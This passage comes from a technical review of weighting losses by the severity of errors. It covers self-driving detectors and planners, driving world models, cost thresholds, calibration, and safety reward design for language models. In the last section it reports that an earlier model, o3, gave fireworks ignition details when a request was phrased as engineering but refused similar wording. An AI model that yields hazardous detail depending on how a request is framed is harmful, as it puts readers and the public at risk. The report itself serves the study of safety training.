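Driving research can measure an outcome closer to harm, because a simulator can check whether a planned path hits anything. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with the detector, the part of a self-driving system that draws a three-dimensional box around each nearby object. Developers usually score a box by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined area. A box placed one meter too close gets the same IoU as one placed one meter too far away, but placing it too far away is more dangerous because the car then has less room than its planner assumes.

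Their loss uses a variant called ego-centric IoU, or EC-IoU, which gives more weight to the side of the object that faces the car. Each point of the true box has the weight

weight = (distance to the box's center / distance to the point)^α

and the score becomes

EC-IoU = weighted overlap / (weighted true area + predicted area − overlap)

If a narrow object directly ahead of the car stretches from 8 to 12 meters away, predicted boxes from 7 to 11 meters and from 9 to 13 meters both have an IoU of 0.60. With α at 2, the closer box has an EC-IoU of 0.66 and the farther one 0.54. Training therefore pushes boxes towards the car when the object's position is uncertain.

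These weights depend only on geometry, so nobody has to rate severity, but distance is a crude measure of danger. The near end of the object in the example has 2.25 times the weight of the far end. If the object were 50 meters away, the ratio would be only 1.17, although a car at highway speed covers 50 meters in less than two seconds. Liao and colleagues suggest adding the time to collision in future work.

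They first tested EC-IoU on two camera-based detectors, using nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. They trained each detector for 12 epochs, then for six more with either the original loss or EC-IoU, and averaged three runs. Both versions therefore had the same amount of training, unlike the two air traffic control models. One measure was NDS-USC, a score that combines ordinary detection quality with a check that each box covers the object and is not too far away. EC-IoU raised this score from 64.2 to 65.4 for one detector and from 64.1 to 64.8 for the other. Mean average precision, a standard score, also rose slightly.

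The gains are small, but there is some evidence that the metric tracks danger. In the group's earlier simulations, NDS-USC had an absolute correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the ordinary detection score.

The second test used SparseDrive, a system that learns detection and path planning together. Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to the detection part of its loss, changed nothing else, and averaged ten runs of each version.

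| Detection loss | Collision rate | Detection score | Tracking score | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.111% | 52.43 | 36.97 | 0.59 m |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.086% | 51.68 | 36.47 | 0.60 m |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.078% | 51.46 | 36.23 | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 30%, while detection, tracking and closeness to the human driver's path all got slightly worse. A developer choosing between these versions by the ordinary detection score would have kept the one with more collisions. Of the trials outside air traffic control, this is the best evidence that a consequence-weighted loss can reduce something close to harm.

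This evidence has two weaknesses. First, collisions were rare in every version. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 annotated moments, so the two rates correspond to roughly seven and five collisions per run. Averaging over ten runs makes the rates steadier, but Liao and colleagues don't report how much the rate varied between runs. Second, a collision here means that the planned path overlapped with recorded traffic, which can't brake or swerve in response.

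The other weakness is that the new version of SparseDrive's detection loss both adds an overlap term, which the original lacks, and weights it. The trial doesn't include a version with α set to zero, which would turn EC-IoU into ordinary IoU. The fall from 0.086% to 0.078% as α rises suggests that the weighting contributes something, but much of the gain could still come from adding any overlap term.

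### The regions around other road users

A driving world model generates video of what may happen next, given the current camera image and a planned path. A car could use it to predict the result of a maneuver before choosing it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that recorded driving nearly always ends safely, so a model trained on it tends to generate safe endings. The paper proposes training on real accident videos and using a loss that gives extra weight to the image regions around other road users.

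The ordinary loss for such a model is the squared error at every position in a compressed version of the video. Road and sky fill most of the picture, so they dominate the loss. The new loss multiplies the error at each position by 1 plus an extra weight, which comes from boxes drawn around vehicles and pedestrians. The extra weight does not depend on how dangerous an object is, so parked cars get it as well as approaching ones.

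The extra weight is also much smaller than the description suggests. The compressed video has 64,000 positions (25 frames of 40 by 64), and the formula scales the extra weights so that their squares add up to 1. If road users cover 5% of the positions, their average extra weight can be at most 1/√3,200, or 0.018. An error on a car then counts about 2% more than an error on the sky. The average can reach 0.125 for a pedestrian who covers only 64 positions, so the formula favors small objects.

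For the main result, the researchers showed the model 100 scenes from half a second before a real collision, and people who did not know which model had made each video judged the outcome. The new model's videos showed a collision in 86% of the scenes, compared with 9% for Vista and 12% for GEM, two existing models. But about 41% of the new model's training clips showed a crash. This difference in data is a more plausible cause than a weight of 1.02, and the researchers did not run this test on a version trained on the same data without the weighting.

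The researchers did compare the model with and without the weighting on another task, in which they specified where a vehicle or pedestrian should move. The weighted version followed those instructions more closely, especially for pedestrians, which the formula weights most heavily. This shows that the weighting improved control over the video, but it doesn't show that the model anticipated danger better.

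On 50 harmless clips from the accident dataset, the whole system wrongly predicted a collision in four (8%), while the other two models each did so in one (2%). On ordinary city driving, no model had a false-alarm rate above 1%.

In a field test with a pedestrian dummy on a cart, the researchers scored videos that each model generated of what would happen if the van braked or drove on. After the dummy had started to cross, the scores favored braking at all 30 decision points with the new model's videos, compared with 9 with Vista's. Before the crossing, the new model's scores favored braking too early at 3 of 30 points. A human drove the van throughout, and the model takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video, so it could not yet have controlled the van.

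### Penalties for unsafe paths

The least favorable result comes from a trial that penalized the dangerous outcomes themselves. CARE-Drive, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, describe, plans the next four seconds of a car's path from camera images. Its score is the PDM Score (PDMS) from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving in which other traffic does not react. In outline, the score for a scene is

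PDMS = collision × road × weighted average of (time to collision, progress, comfort)

The first factor drops partway or to zero if the car causes a collision, and the second drops to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. Everything else affects the score only if the path passes these two checks. The score is averaged over scenes and ranges from 0 to 100.

Even with these multipliers, a system can score higher and be less safe. CARE-Drive scored 88.8 on the full test of 12,146 scenes, against 88.0 for an earlier system, AutoVLA, though the interval for the difference includes zero. AutoVLA did better on collisions (99.0 against 98.4) and time to collision (96.9 against 95.3), while CARE-Drive did better at staying on the road and making progress.

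In the first of two training phases, Ma and colleagues trained the model to imitate human driving and weighted difficult scenes more heavily. Before every epoch except the first, they scored the model's path for each scene. If the score was more than one point below that of the human driver's path, they gave the scene twice the weight of the others. With the same starting point, seed and number of epochs, this raised the full-test score from 85.863 to 86.462. They ran each version only once.

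A variant doubled the weight only when the model did worse than the human driver at avoiding collisions or staying on the road. On 497 validation scenes, it scored 87.534, compared with 87.611 for the difficulty-weighted model, and its total safety penalty was the same. Weighting by safety failures thus had no advantage over weighting by general difficulty, although the variant also measured difficulty slightly differently.

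The gain from difficulty weighting also nearly vanished after the second phase. The full system then scored 88.837, compared with 88.810 for an earlier system whose first phase had used no such weights, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

The second phase used reinforcement learning to correct the car's position and heading along its path. For each scene, the program samples eight candidate paths, scores them in simulation and raises the probability of the better ones. This method doesn't need the gradients of the scores, so the metric itself can serve as the training objective. Ma and colleagues then tested whether an extra penalty for collisions and leaving the road would make the system safer. They subtracted it from the reward for positions in one version and from the reward for headings in another.

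| Version | Validation score, 497 scenes | Full-test score | Change (interval) | Scenes with collision penalty | Scenes off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 90.675 | 88.837 | | 204 | 497 |
| Penalty on positions | 90.819 | 88.682 | −0.155 (−0.383 to 0.078) | 208 | 502 |
| Penalty on headings | 90.949 | 88.655 | −0.182 (−0.379 to 0.014) | 201 | 522 |

Both penalties raised the validation score and lowered the full-test score. Ma and colleagues widened the intervals to allow for making two comparisons, and both full-test intervals include zero, so the penalties may have done no damage. Without that adjustment, the interval for the heading penalty runs from −0.354 to −0.012 and excludes zero. Either way, the full test shows no sign of a benefit. With the heading penalty, three fewer scenes had a collision penalty, but the car left the road in 25 more, even though the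 heading penalty covered both kinds of failure.

The validation set was too small to guide the choice. If one of its 497 scenes goes from complete failure to a perfect score, the average rises by 0.20, so the apparent gains of 0.144 and 0.274 each amount to about one scene. A team that stopped here would have adopted the heading penalty and believed the car had become safer.

The penalty may have failed to help because of how it enters training. Suppose two safe candidate paths score 0.9 and 0.8, and a third that ends in a collision scores 0. Subtracting another 1 from the collision's score widens its gap to the nearest safe path from 0.8 to 1.8, while the two safe paths remain 0.1 apart. Ma and colleagues rescale these differences to keep the overall strength of the training signal constant, so the difference between the safe paths counts for less. That difference may reflect how close the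 car comes to another vehicle. When the metric already penalizes the worst errors heavily, giving them more weight can weaken the training signal from other useful differences.

### The trials compared

| Trial | What got more weight | What improved | What worsened | Was harm itself measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMRI | One chosen image class | Recall on that class, by 0.6 to 9.3 points | Recall on some other classes | No |
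| Weighted cross-entropy on the same images | One chosen image class | Recall, such as 88.8% to 93.7% for airplanes | Accuracy, 87.9% to 87.2% in that case | No |
| Arabic medical answers | Questions that a classifier rated as severe | An undefined overall score | No separate results | No |
| EC-IoU, detection only | The near side of objects | Ordinary and safety-oriented scores, by about a point | No loss in the overall scores | No |
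| EC-IoU, full driving system | The near side of objects | Collision rate, 0.111% to 0.078% | Detection and tracking, slightly | Partly: simulated collisions with recorded traffic |
| Driving world model | Image regions around road users | Control over how road users move in the video | False collisions, 8% against 2%, for the whole system | No |
| CARE-Drive, difficult scenes | Scenes where the model did worse than a human | Planning score, by 0.600 | No reported loss, but the gain nearly vanished after later training | Partly: in simulation |
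| CARE-Drive, safety penalties | Collisions and leaving the road | Score on the small validation set | Full-test score and total safety failures, slightly | Partly: in simulation |

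## Weighting the loss or adjusting the decision afterwards

Each of these trials changed how the model was trained. The main alternative is to train the model with plain cross-entropy and account for the consequences of errors only when the system turns a probability into a decision.

### Cost thresholds

In the pneumonia example, where a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm is the better choice above a probability of 1%. More generally, if a false positive costs C_FP, a false negative costs C_FN and right answers cost nothing, a positive decision on a case with probability p is cheaper when

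p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out this rule for machine learning. One of its examples is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate, because the possible loss is much greater than the annoyance to the customer.

Weighted training aims at the same decisions. If pneumonia cases count 99 times in the loss, the best output for a patient whose true probability is 0.05 is

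(99 × 0.05) / (99 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 4.95 / 5.90 = 0.84

Both models raise the alarm, because the weighted model's output of 0.84 is above its threshold of 0.5 and the unweighted model's output of 0.05 is above its threshold of 0.01. The weighted model outputs exactly 0.5 for a patient with a 1% risk, so the two thresholds mark the same risk and two perfect models would never disagree.

Elkan also worked out how to get this effect by changing the training set. To move the threshold from 0.5 to t, a developer multiplies the number of negative examples by t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 1%, a hospital would keep one in 99 of its pneumonia-free X-rays, or keep them all and give each a weight of 1/99.

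Elkan recommended training on the unaltered data and then using the predicted probabilities to make decisions. He argued that changing the balance of the classes had little effect on what the standard methods of the time learned. A Bayesian classifier, for example, learns a separate description of each class, so a new balance changes only the base rates it combines with those descriptions. He also proved that one criterion for growing decision trees picks the same splits regardless of the class balance. Neither argument covers neural networks, in which the loss weights affect every gradient step.

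With a threshold, developers can change how much each type of error counts without retraining the model. This matters when the right weight is uncertain, as it is for conditions in air traffic control. The weight can also depend on the situation, so a possible altitude error could count for more when another aircraft is already at that level.

When there are more than two possible answers, there is no single threshold. Lecture slides from LMU, a university in Munich, give the general rule, which is to choose the answer j with the lowest expected cost:

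expected cost of j = Σ p(k) × C(j, k)

Here p(k) is the probability that the true answer is k, and C(j, k) is the cost of answering j when the true answer is k. Suppose a model that rates pilots' readbacks gives "correct" a probability of 0.60, "high risk" 0.30, "critical" 0.08 and "extreme" 0.02. If each level of underrating costs 5 and each level of overrating costs 1, the expected costs of the four answers, in the same order, are 2.6, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5. The system should answer "high risk" because it has the lowest expected cost, although "correct" is twice as probable.

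### Tests on X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues compared the two methods in *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper from November 2025. They trained one set of models with weighted cross-entropy and another with plain cross-entropy, then applied the weights to the second set's probabilities using the formula that turns 0.05 into 0.84.

For the X-ray tests, they trained a standard image network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one disease or none. For the photographs, they fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In six of the seven settings, one class had 99 times the weight of every other class. In the seventh, each class had a weight inversely proportional to its frequency. They ran each version five times.

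They judged the models by the weighted loss on test images, where lower is better, and by what they call classification utility, which adds up the weights of the images that the model classifies correctly. The table shows averages over the five runs.

| Class with the higher weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
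| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| X-rays, inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

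In all seven settings, adjusting the decision after training gave a lower weighted loss than training on that loss directly. In every setting except infiltration, the worst adjusted run beat the best weighted one. For pneumonia, the adjusted models also had a lower weighted loss after every epoch.

The differences in utility are less impressive, with none for cardiomegaly or infiltration and only 0.001 for cats. This is partly because utility depends only on the final classification, so a better probability doesn't increase utility unless it changes that classification. Pneumonia had the largest relative gain, 5.8%, but only 0.3% of the training images show it. If it is equally rare in the test set, that set has about 55 pneumonia images, and repeating the training five times doesn't remove the uncertainty from such a small sample.

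Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted pneumonia models without any adjustment, and these did worse than the weighted ones on both measures. So a developer who plans to keep the default decision rule is better off weighting the loss. Weighted losses may owe some of their good reputation to comparisons with unadjusted models, where the weighted model benefits from a correction that could have been applied to the other model without retraining.

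### Why heavy weights might weaken learning

Autor and colleagues argue that a loss rewards a model both for telling cases apart and for choosing the right answer given what it can tell. They say heavy weights lead to the right choices but reduce the reward for telling cases apart.

The two-class case shows how this could happen. Let a and b be the weights of the two classes, and let q be the probability of the first class given everything the model has learned to see in an image. The best output is, as before,

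p* = aq / (aq + b(1 − q))

With a ratio of 99 to 1, a q of 0.2 gives an output of 0.96, and a q of 0.8 gives 0.997. The two patients are very different, but the model should say almost the same thing about both. The average loss that remains when the model gives its best output is

R(q) = −aq ln p* − b(1 − q) ln(1 − p*)

Suppose a model can't tell the patients in some group apart and gives all of them a q of 0.5. It could learn a cue that splits them into two halves, with a q of 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. With both weights at 1, learning the cue lowers the remaining loss from 0.693 to 0.500, a drop of 0.193. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same average but a ratio of 99 to 1, the loss falls from 0.056 to 0.048, a drop of only 0.008. This drop is about 24 times smaller, so training pushes the model much less strongly to learn the cue.

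However, the effect is different for other values of q. Differentiating R(q) twice shows how much a small distinction between patients is worth under the weighted loss, relative to the unweighted one:

relative reward = ab / (aq + b(1 − q))

With the same weights, this is 0.04 when q is 0.5, exactly 1 when q is 0.01, and 1.8 when q is 0.001. So the weighted loss reduces the reward for distinctions far above the 1% threshold and raises it for those below. That seems to be what the hospital wants, because patients at 20% and 80% both get an alarm whether or not the model can tell them apart.

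Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is higher at extreme probabilities and say that weighted training might work best where early learning is very easy. But this is a problem for their explanation of the pneumonia result, because only 0.3% of the images show pneumonia, so most patients must have a low q, where the two-class calculation predicts no loss of reward. Their explanation could still be right if the middle of the range matters indirectly. A network might learn what pneumonia looks like from fairly clear cases and only then become able to judge the doubtful ones.

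A second possibility is that the weights reduce learning about all the other classes. In the CIFAR-10 test, the weights add up to 10, with 9.2 for cats and 0.09 for each of the other nine classes. Training then gains little from telling dogs from deer, although what the network learns about dogs probably helps it recognize cats. In CIFAR-100, the other classes keep a weight of about 0.5, and the advantage of adjusting afterwards was smaller, at 15% of the weighted loss compared with 27% in CIFAR-10. An earlier study by three of the authors, which only separated pneumonia from everything else, also found a small effect. These results fit Autor and colleagues' conclusion that the problem grows with the number of classes, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

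Noise could also explain much of the result. The training set had about 64,000 X-rays, of which roughly 190 show pneumonia. When these 190 are weighted 99 to 1 against the rest, they have 23% of the total weight. Statisticians measure the effective size of a weighted sample as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is about 3,500 here. The weighted loss is about as noisy as an unweighted loss based on 3,500 images, and the network can lower it considerably by memorizing a few patients.

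Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, based on the classical theorem that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They object that unweighted training should then win without any adjustment, and it doesn't. This objection isn't conclusive, because weights in the classical setting don't change the quantity the model estimates, whereas class weights change the probabilities it should output. Without adjustment, the unweighted model's probabilities are wrong for the weighted objective, however precise they are. After adjustment, both models estimate the same quantity, and noise could then explain the difference in their performance. Repeating the test with different numbers of X-rays would help, because the gap should shrink with more data if noise is the cause.

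### When training on the objective should win

Operations researchers have studied the same choice for problems such as planning routes and ordering stock. Usually a model first predicts the unknown quantities, and a separate program then finds the best decision. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) points out that the usual training loss does not account for that decision. Suppose two roads take 10 and 12 minutes. If the model predicts 5 and 7 minutes, its errors are large, but the program still picks the faster road. If it predicts 11.2 and 11.0, its errors are small, but the program picks the slower one. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model on the outcome of the decision, such as the travel time on the chosen road.

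*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves when each approach is better. Estimate-then-optimize fits a statistical model by maximum likelihood, which for classification is the same as minimizing cross-entropy, and takes the consequences into account afterwards, when choosing a decision. Integrated estimation chooses the model whose decisions would have had the best results on past data. The paper compares the two by regret, which is how much worse a decision is than the best possible one.

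Which method does better depends on whether the chosen family of models contains the true distribution. If it does, and there are enough data, estimate-then-optimize has lower regret, both on average and across the whole distribution of regret. If it doesn't, integrated estimation does at least as well in the long run, and more data doesn't remove estimate-then-optimize's disadvantage.

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy illustrates both results. Each day it orders doses of a drug that spoils overnight, and running one dose short is 99 times as bad as having one left over. Expected loss is lowest when the order covers demand on 99% of days. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, so small values are common and very large ones are rare. The best order is then 461 doses, with an expected loss of 461, where each leftover dose counts as 1.

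If the pharmacy wrongly assumes a bell curve and fits it by maximum likelihood, it gets the right mean and spread but the wrong tail. It orders 333 doses, and its expected cost is 592, or 29% more. Integrated estimation would instead fit a bell curve that leads to an order near 461. That curve would describe ordinary days badly, but the pharmacy only needs it to produce the right order.

If the pharmacy correctly assumes an exponential distribution, estimate-then-optimize does better. It only has to estimate the mean, and every day's demand helps with that. Integrated estimation picks the order that would have been cheapest in the past, which depends mainly on the few days with the highest demand. With 1,000 days of data, the average regret is about 1 for estimate-then-optimize and 5 for integrated estimation. Both are much smaller than the regret of 131 from assuming the wrong distribution,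 so a pharmacy with plenty of data and doubts about its model should prefer integrated estimation.

Most real problems lie between these cases. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, find that the traditional approach, estimate-then-optimize, can still be better when the model is only slightly wrong. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) notes that practically every model is wrong to some degree. It finds that when the model's error is large relative to the noise in the data, integrated estimation beats estimate-then-optimize, and choosing the decision directly from past data, without a model, beats both.

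Decision-focused methods also require extra computation. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* that these methods often have to solve the planning problem repeatedly during training. Class weights add almost no computation to training.

A large neural network can represent almost any relation between an image and a diagnosis, so it is closer to the pharmacy with the right curve. A heavy weight on a rare class then mainly adds noise, which fits the results of Autor and colleagues. Poor images don't change this, because a blurred X-ray only makes the true probability less extreme, and a flexible model can learn that. A model limited to straight lines is closer to the pharmacy with the wrong curve. The theorems assume a fixed number of parameters and a growing amount of data, but large networks often have more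 parameters than examples, so for them the theorems are only a guide.

### Nine business datasets

*Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) compared simple and flexible models on nine public datasets on fraud, marketing, lost customers and credit, where the amount of money an error costs varies from case to case. In the fraud data, for example, investigating a transaction costs 10 and missing a fraud costs the whole amount. The probability of fraud above which a transaction should be investigated is therefore 10 divided by the amount, which is 50% for a transaction of 20 and 2% for one of 500.

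They trained logistic regression (a linear model), a small neural network and gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. A perfect model has savings of 1, and a model no better than giving every case the same answer has savings of 0. The table shows averages over the nine datasets.

| Training and decision rule | Logistic regression | Neural network | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
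| Plain cross-entropy, threshold 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Plain cross-entropy, cost threshold for each case | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Weighted cross-entropy, threshold 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Weighted cross-entropy, cost threshold for each case | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Expected cost as the loss, cost threshold for each case | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The results roughly match the theory. Only logistic regression, the least flexible model, gained from putting the costs into training, and the gain was small. The two flexible models did best with plain cross-entropy and a cost threshold, though weighted training was only 0.01 behind for the neural network. Ignoring the costs made results worse by far more than the two methods differed from each other.

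The fourth row shows what happens when developers account for the consequences of errors twice. The weighted model already outputs 0.84 for a patient whose true probability is 5%. If a hospital also applied a 1% threshold to the output, it would raise the alarm for everyone with a true probability above about 1 in 9,800.

Weighting did better when the decision rule couldn't use individual costs. With one threshold based on average costs, the plain neural network saved 0.35, while the weighted one saved 0.40 at the default threshold. The weights had given the model some information about which cases were expensive. A system whose later stages receive only a yes or no, without the probability or the cost, might benefit from weighting for the same reason.

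### Damage to calibration

Weighted training makes a model's probabilities wrong on purpose. This does no harm if software only compares them with 0.5, but a doctor who reads "84%" will probably think the patient is more likely than not to have pneumonia, when the true probability is 5%.

Corrections for rare classes have the same effect, even when nobody intends to treat one kind of error as worse than another. If 0.3% of X-rays show pneumonia, balancing the classes makes the model behave as if half of all patients had it. The model then gives a patient with a true probability of 1% a probability of 77%. The ranking of patients may be as good as before, so a developer who checks only the ranking could miss the inflated probabilities.

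Vanderschueren and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predicted probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Plain cross-entropy scored 0.07 with all three types of model. Weighted cross-entropy scored between 0.13 and 0.16, and using the expected cost as the loss scored between 0.19 and 0.24.

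The researchers repaired most of this damage by recalibrating the models with isotonic regression, which uses separate data to map each output to an observed frequency without reversing the order of any two cases. All nine models then scored 0.07 or 0.08. Developers can also undo known class weights by dividing each class's output by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which turns 0.84 back into 0.05.

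The formula assumes that the weights had their full effect. In a large network that trains for a long time, the effect can fade, and the output for a patient with a 5% risk may be close to 0.05 despite the weights. Dividing by 99 would then turn 0.05 into 0.0005 and put the patient far below the threshold. Recalibrating on observed cases avoids this because it doesn't assume the weights had a particular effect.

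Adjusting the decision afterwards also relies on calibrated probabilities, which plain cross-entropy doesn't guarantee. The growing margins that make weights lose their effect also push probabilities towards 0 and 1. A threshold of 1% is particularly demanding, because the developer has to know that about one in a hundred cases with an output of 0.01 is positive. A sample of 1,000 such cases would contain 10 positives on average, but chance alone will often make it 7 or 13. Autor and colleagues applied their weights after training without recalibrating first and still got better results than weighted training, so the probabilities don't have to be perfect.

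### Choosing among generated answers

None of these experiments involved generated text. A language model that extracts fields or answers a patient's question chooses one token at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands, so developers can't set a single threshold for the whole answer.

Token weights also work differently from class weights. A token's weight depends on its field, so when a model is about to write a digit of an altitude, all the candidate digits have the same weight. The weight cancels out, and the probabilities that minimize the loss are the same as without weights. These probabilities change only where the candidate tokens have different weights, for example where the model could either start a condition or close the answer.

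Adjusting the decision afterwards can't replace weighting for the digits, because there is no distortion to reproduce. If weighting helps, it must improve what the model learns. Moderate weights also add little noise. If four of an answer's 100 tokens have a weight of 3 and the rest have 1, the effective number of tokens falls by 12%, compared with about 94% in the pneumonia test. The X-ray results are therefore weak evidence against the weights used in air traffic control. Chang and colleagues' own comparison can't settle whether those weights help, because the unweighted model was so poor.

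The closest counterpart to a cost threshold for whole answers is to sample several and choose the one with the lowest expected cost. In speech recognition and machine translation, this is known as minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system treats each sample in turn as if it were the truth and computes

expected cost of answer a = average of C(a, s) over all samples s

Suppose a model reads a noisy instruction ten times. Six of its answers have no condition, and four include "after passing RIVER". If the penalty is 5 for dropping a real condition and 1 for adding a false one, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for the answer without the condition and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the answer with it. The system should keep the condition, even though most answers leave it out.

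This doesn't help when every wrong choice is equally dangerous. If five samples give one altitude and five give another, both altitudes have the same expected loss. The useful alternative is to ask the controller to repeat the instruction. If a wrong altitude has a loss of 10 and a repeat has a loss of 1, the system should ask whenever its best candidate has a probability below 90%.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare dangers. A reading with a probability of 1% will be missing from ten samples 90% of the time, and a developer would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When there are only a few possible readings, it is better to compute the model's probability for each one directly.

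The sample frequencies also have to match the true ones. Developers often lower the temperature, which makes a model favor its most probable tokens. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of a 10% alternative to 1.2%, so the samples could miss the reading that the cost rule is meant to catch. Developers should draw these samples from a model and at a temperature that they have checked against real outcomes.

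Defining the cost function is often the hardest part. Air traffic instructions have a fixed list of fields, so a program can compare two answers and add up the weights of the differences. But two pieces of medical advice may differ in wording, emphasis and urgency, and someone has to decide which differences could hurt the patient. A second language model could make that judgement, but the system would choose whichever answers that model rated as safe, including any it rated wrongly.

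## Severity in the safety training of language models

To weight individual tokens, developers need a correct answer to train the model on. But a question about explosives may have many acceptable answers, and whether an answer is harmful can depend on how its sentences combine. Developers therefore often use reinforcement learning to train models on scores for whole answers, as Ma and colleagues did with driving paths. A scoring program gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

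The simplest way to include severity is to give answers a lower reward the more severe their harm. Developers can also set a limit on harm or change the weight of a safety term during training.

### Grading the severity of unsafe answers

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used a graded reward to train GPT-5. Earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. The older o3 model gave detailed instructions for igniting a fireworks compound when the request read like an engineering question, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. The new method scores the answer instead of the request:

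reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. An answer that fully follows OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 1, one with a severe or definite violation gets 0, and one with a borderline violation of low severity falls in between. An answer can earn a helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful, safe alternative.

Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.5 because its details are a borderline violation, while a general overview has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety score of 1. The detailed answer gets a reward of 0.5 and the overview gets 0.6, so training favors the overview.

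The reward distinguishes between levels of severity only among mild violations. Severe and catastrophic violations both receive a reward of 0, as does a safe but completely unhelpful answer.

The reward also implicitly sets how bad a severe violation is relative to an unnecessarily vague answer. Suppose the model can't tell whether the graders will consider the detailed answer harmless or a severe violation. The expected reward for the detailed answer is then the probability that it is harmless, which exceeds the overview's reward of 0.6 whenever the risk of a severe violation is below 40%. To make a severe violation 99 times as bad as an unnecessarily vague answer, the graders would have to give the overview a helpfulness of 0.99. How cautious the model becomes therefore depends on how generously the graders score safe alternatives.

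Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new methods on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in the training method. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a language model graded the answers against the content policy.

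GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was higher than o3's by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the new method improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on malicious ones, except for a small decline on those about illegal activity.

A separate grader rated the harm in the unsafe answers without seeing the policy. On 620 prompts about biological risks, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair differed in the same direction.

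These percentages can mislead, because a model can lower the share of its errors that are severe just by making more mild ones. Human ratings of all answers avoid this problem, and by that measure the worst answers did become rarer. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 33% fewer answers as clearly unsafe under the new method. The share they rated unsafe or borderline unsafe fell by just under a quarter, from about 13% to 10%.

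The comparison can't show how much of this improvement came from grading severity, because the new method also rewards safe alternatives and starts from example answers that include a partial response as well as full compliance and refusal. A model that has learned to give an overview will make milder mistakes even if its reward treats all violations alike. To isolate the effect, OpenAI could round every safety score to 0 or 1 and leave the rest of the training unchanged, but Yuan and colleagues don't report doing this.

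### A limit on average harm

With a constraint, developers choose how much harm to allow, and training determines the weight. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced this approach for language models. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In Safe RLHF, people compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. The helpfulness comparisons are used to train a reward model, and the harm comparisons a cost model.

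Training then maximizes the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below a limit d. It does this by giving each answer the score

score = reward − λ × (cost − d)

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *BeaverTails* (2023), which applied the method to a model with seven billion parameters, describes λ as an adaptive coefficient that controls the weight of cost in training. The algorithm alternates between updating the language model and λ, and estimates the current cost with a moving average.

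Suppose the limit on average cost is 0, a harmful answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and a safer one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the harmful answer scores 3.5 and the safer one 2.5. If the average cost is still too high and λ rises to 1, the scores become 2 and 3, so training favors the safer answer. The class weights of Rangwani and colleagues similarly grow for as long as the model violates a constraint.

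Later methods change how reward is traded off against cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost after training, while the model generates an answer, without changing the model's parameters.

In all of these methods, the cost model's scale matters. A cost model trained on comparisons uses the formula

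probability that people judge A more harmful than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(cost of A − cost of B))

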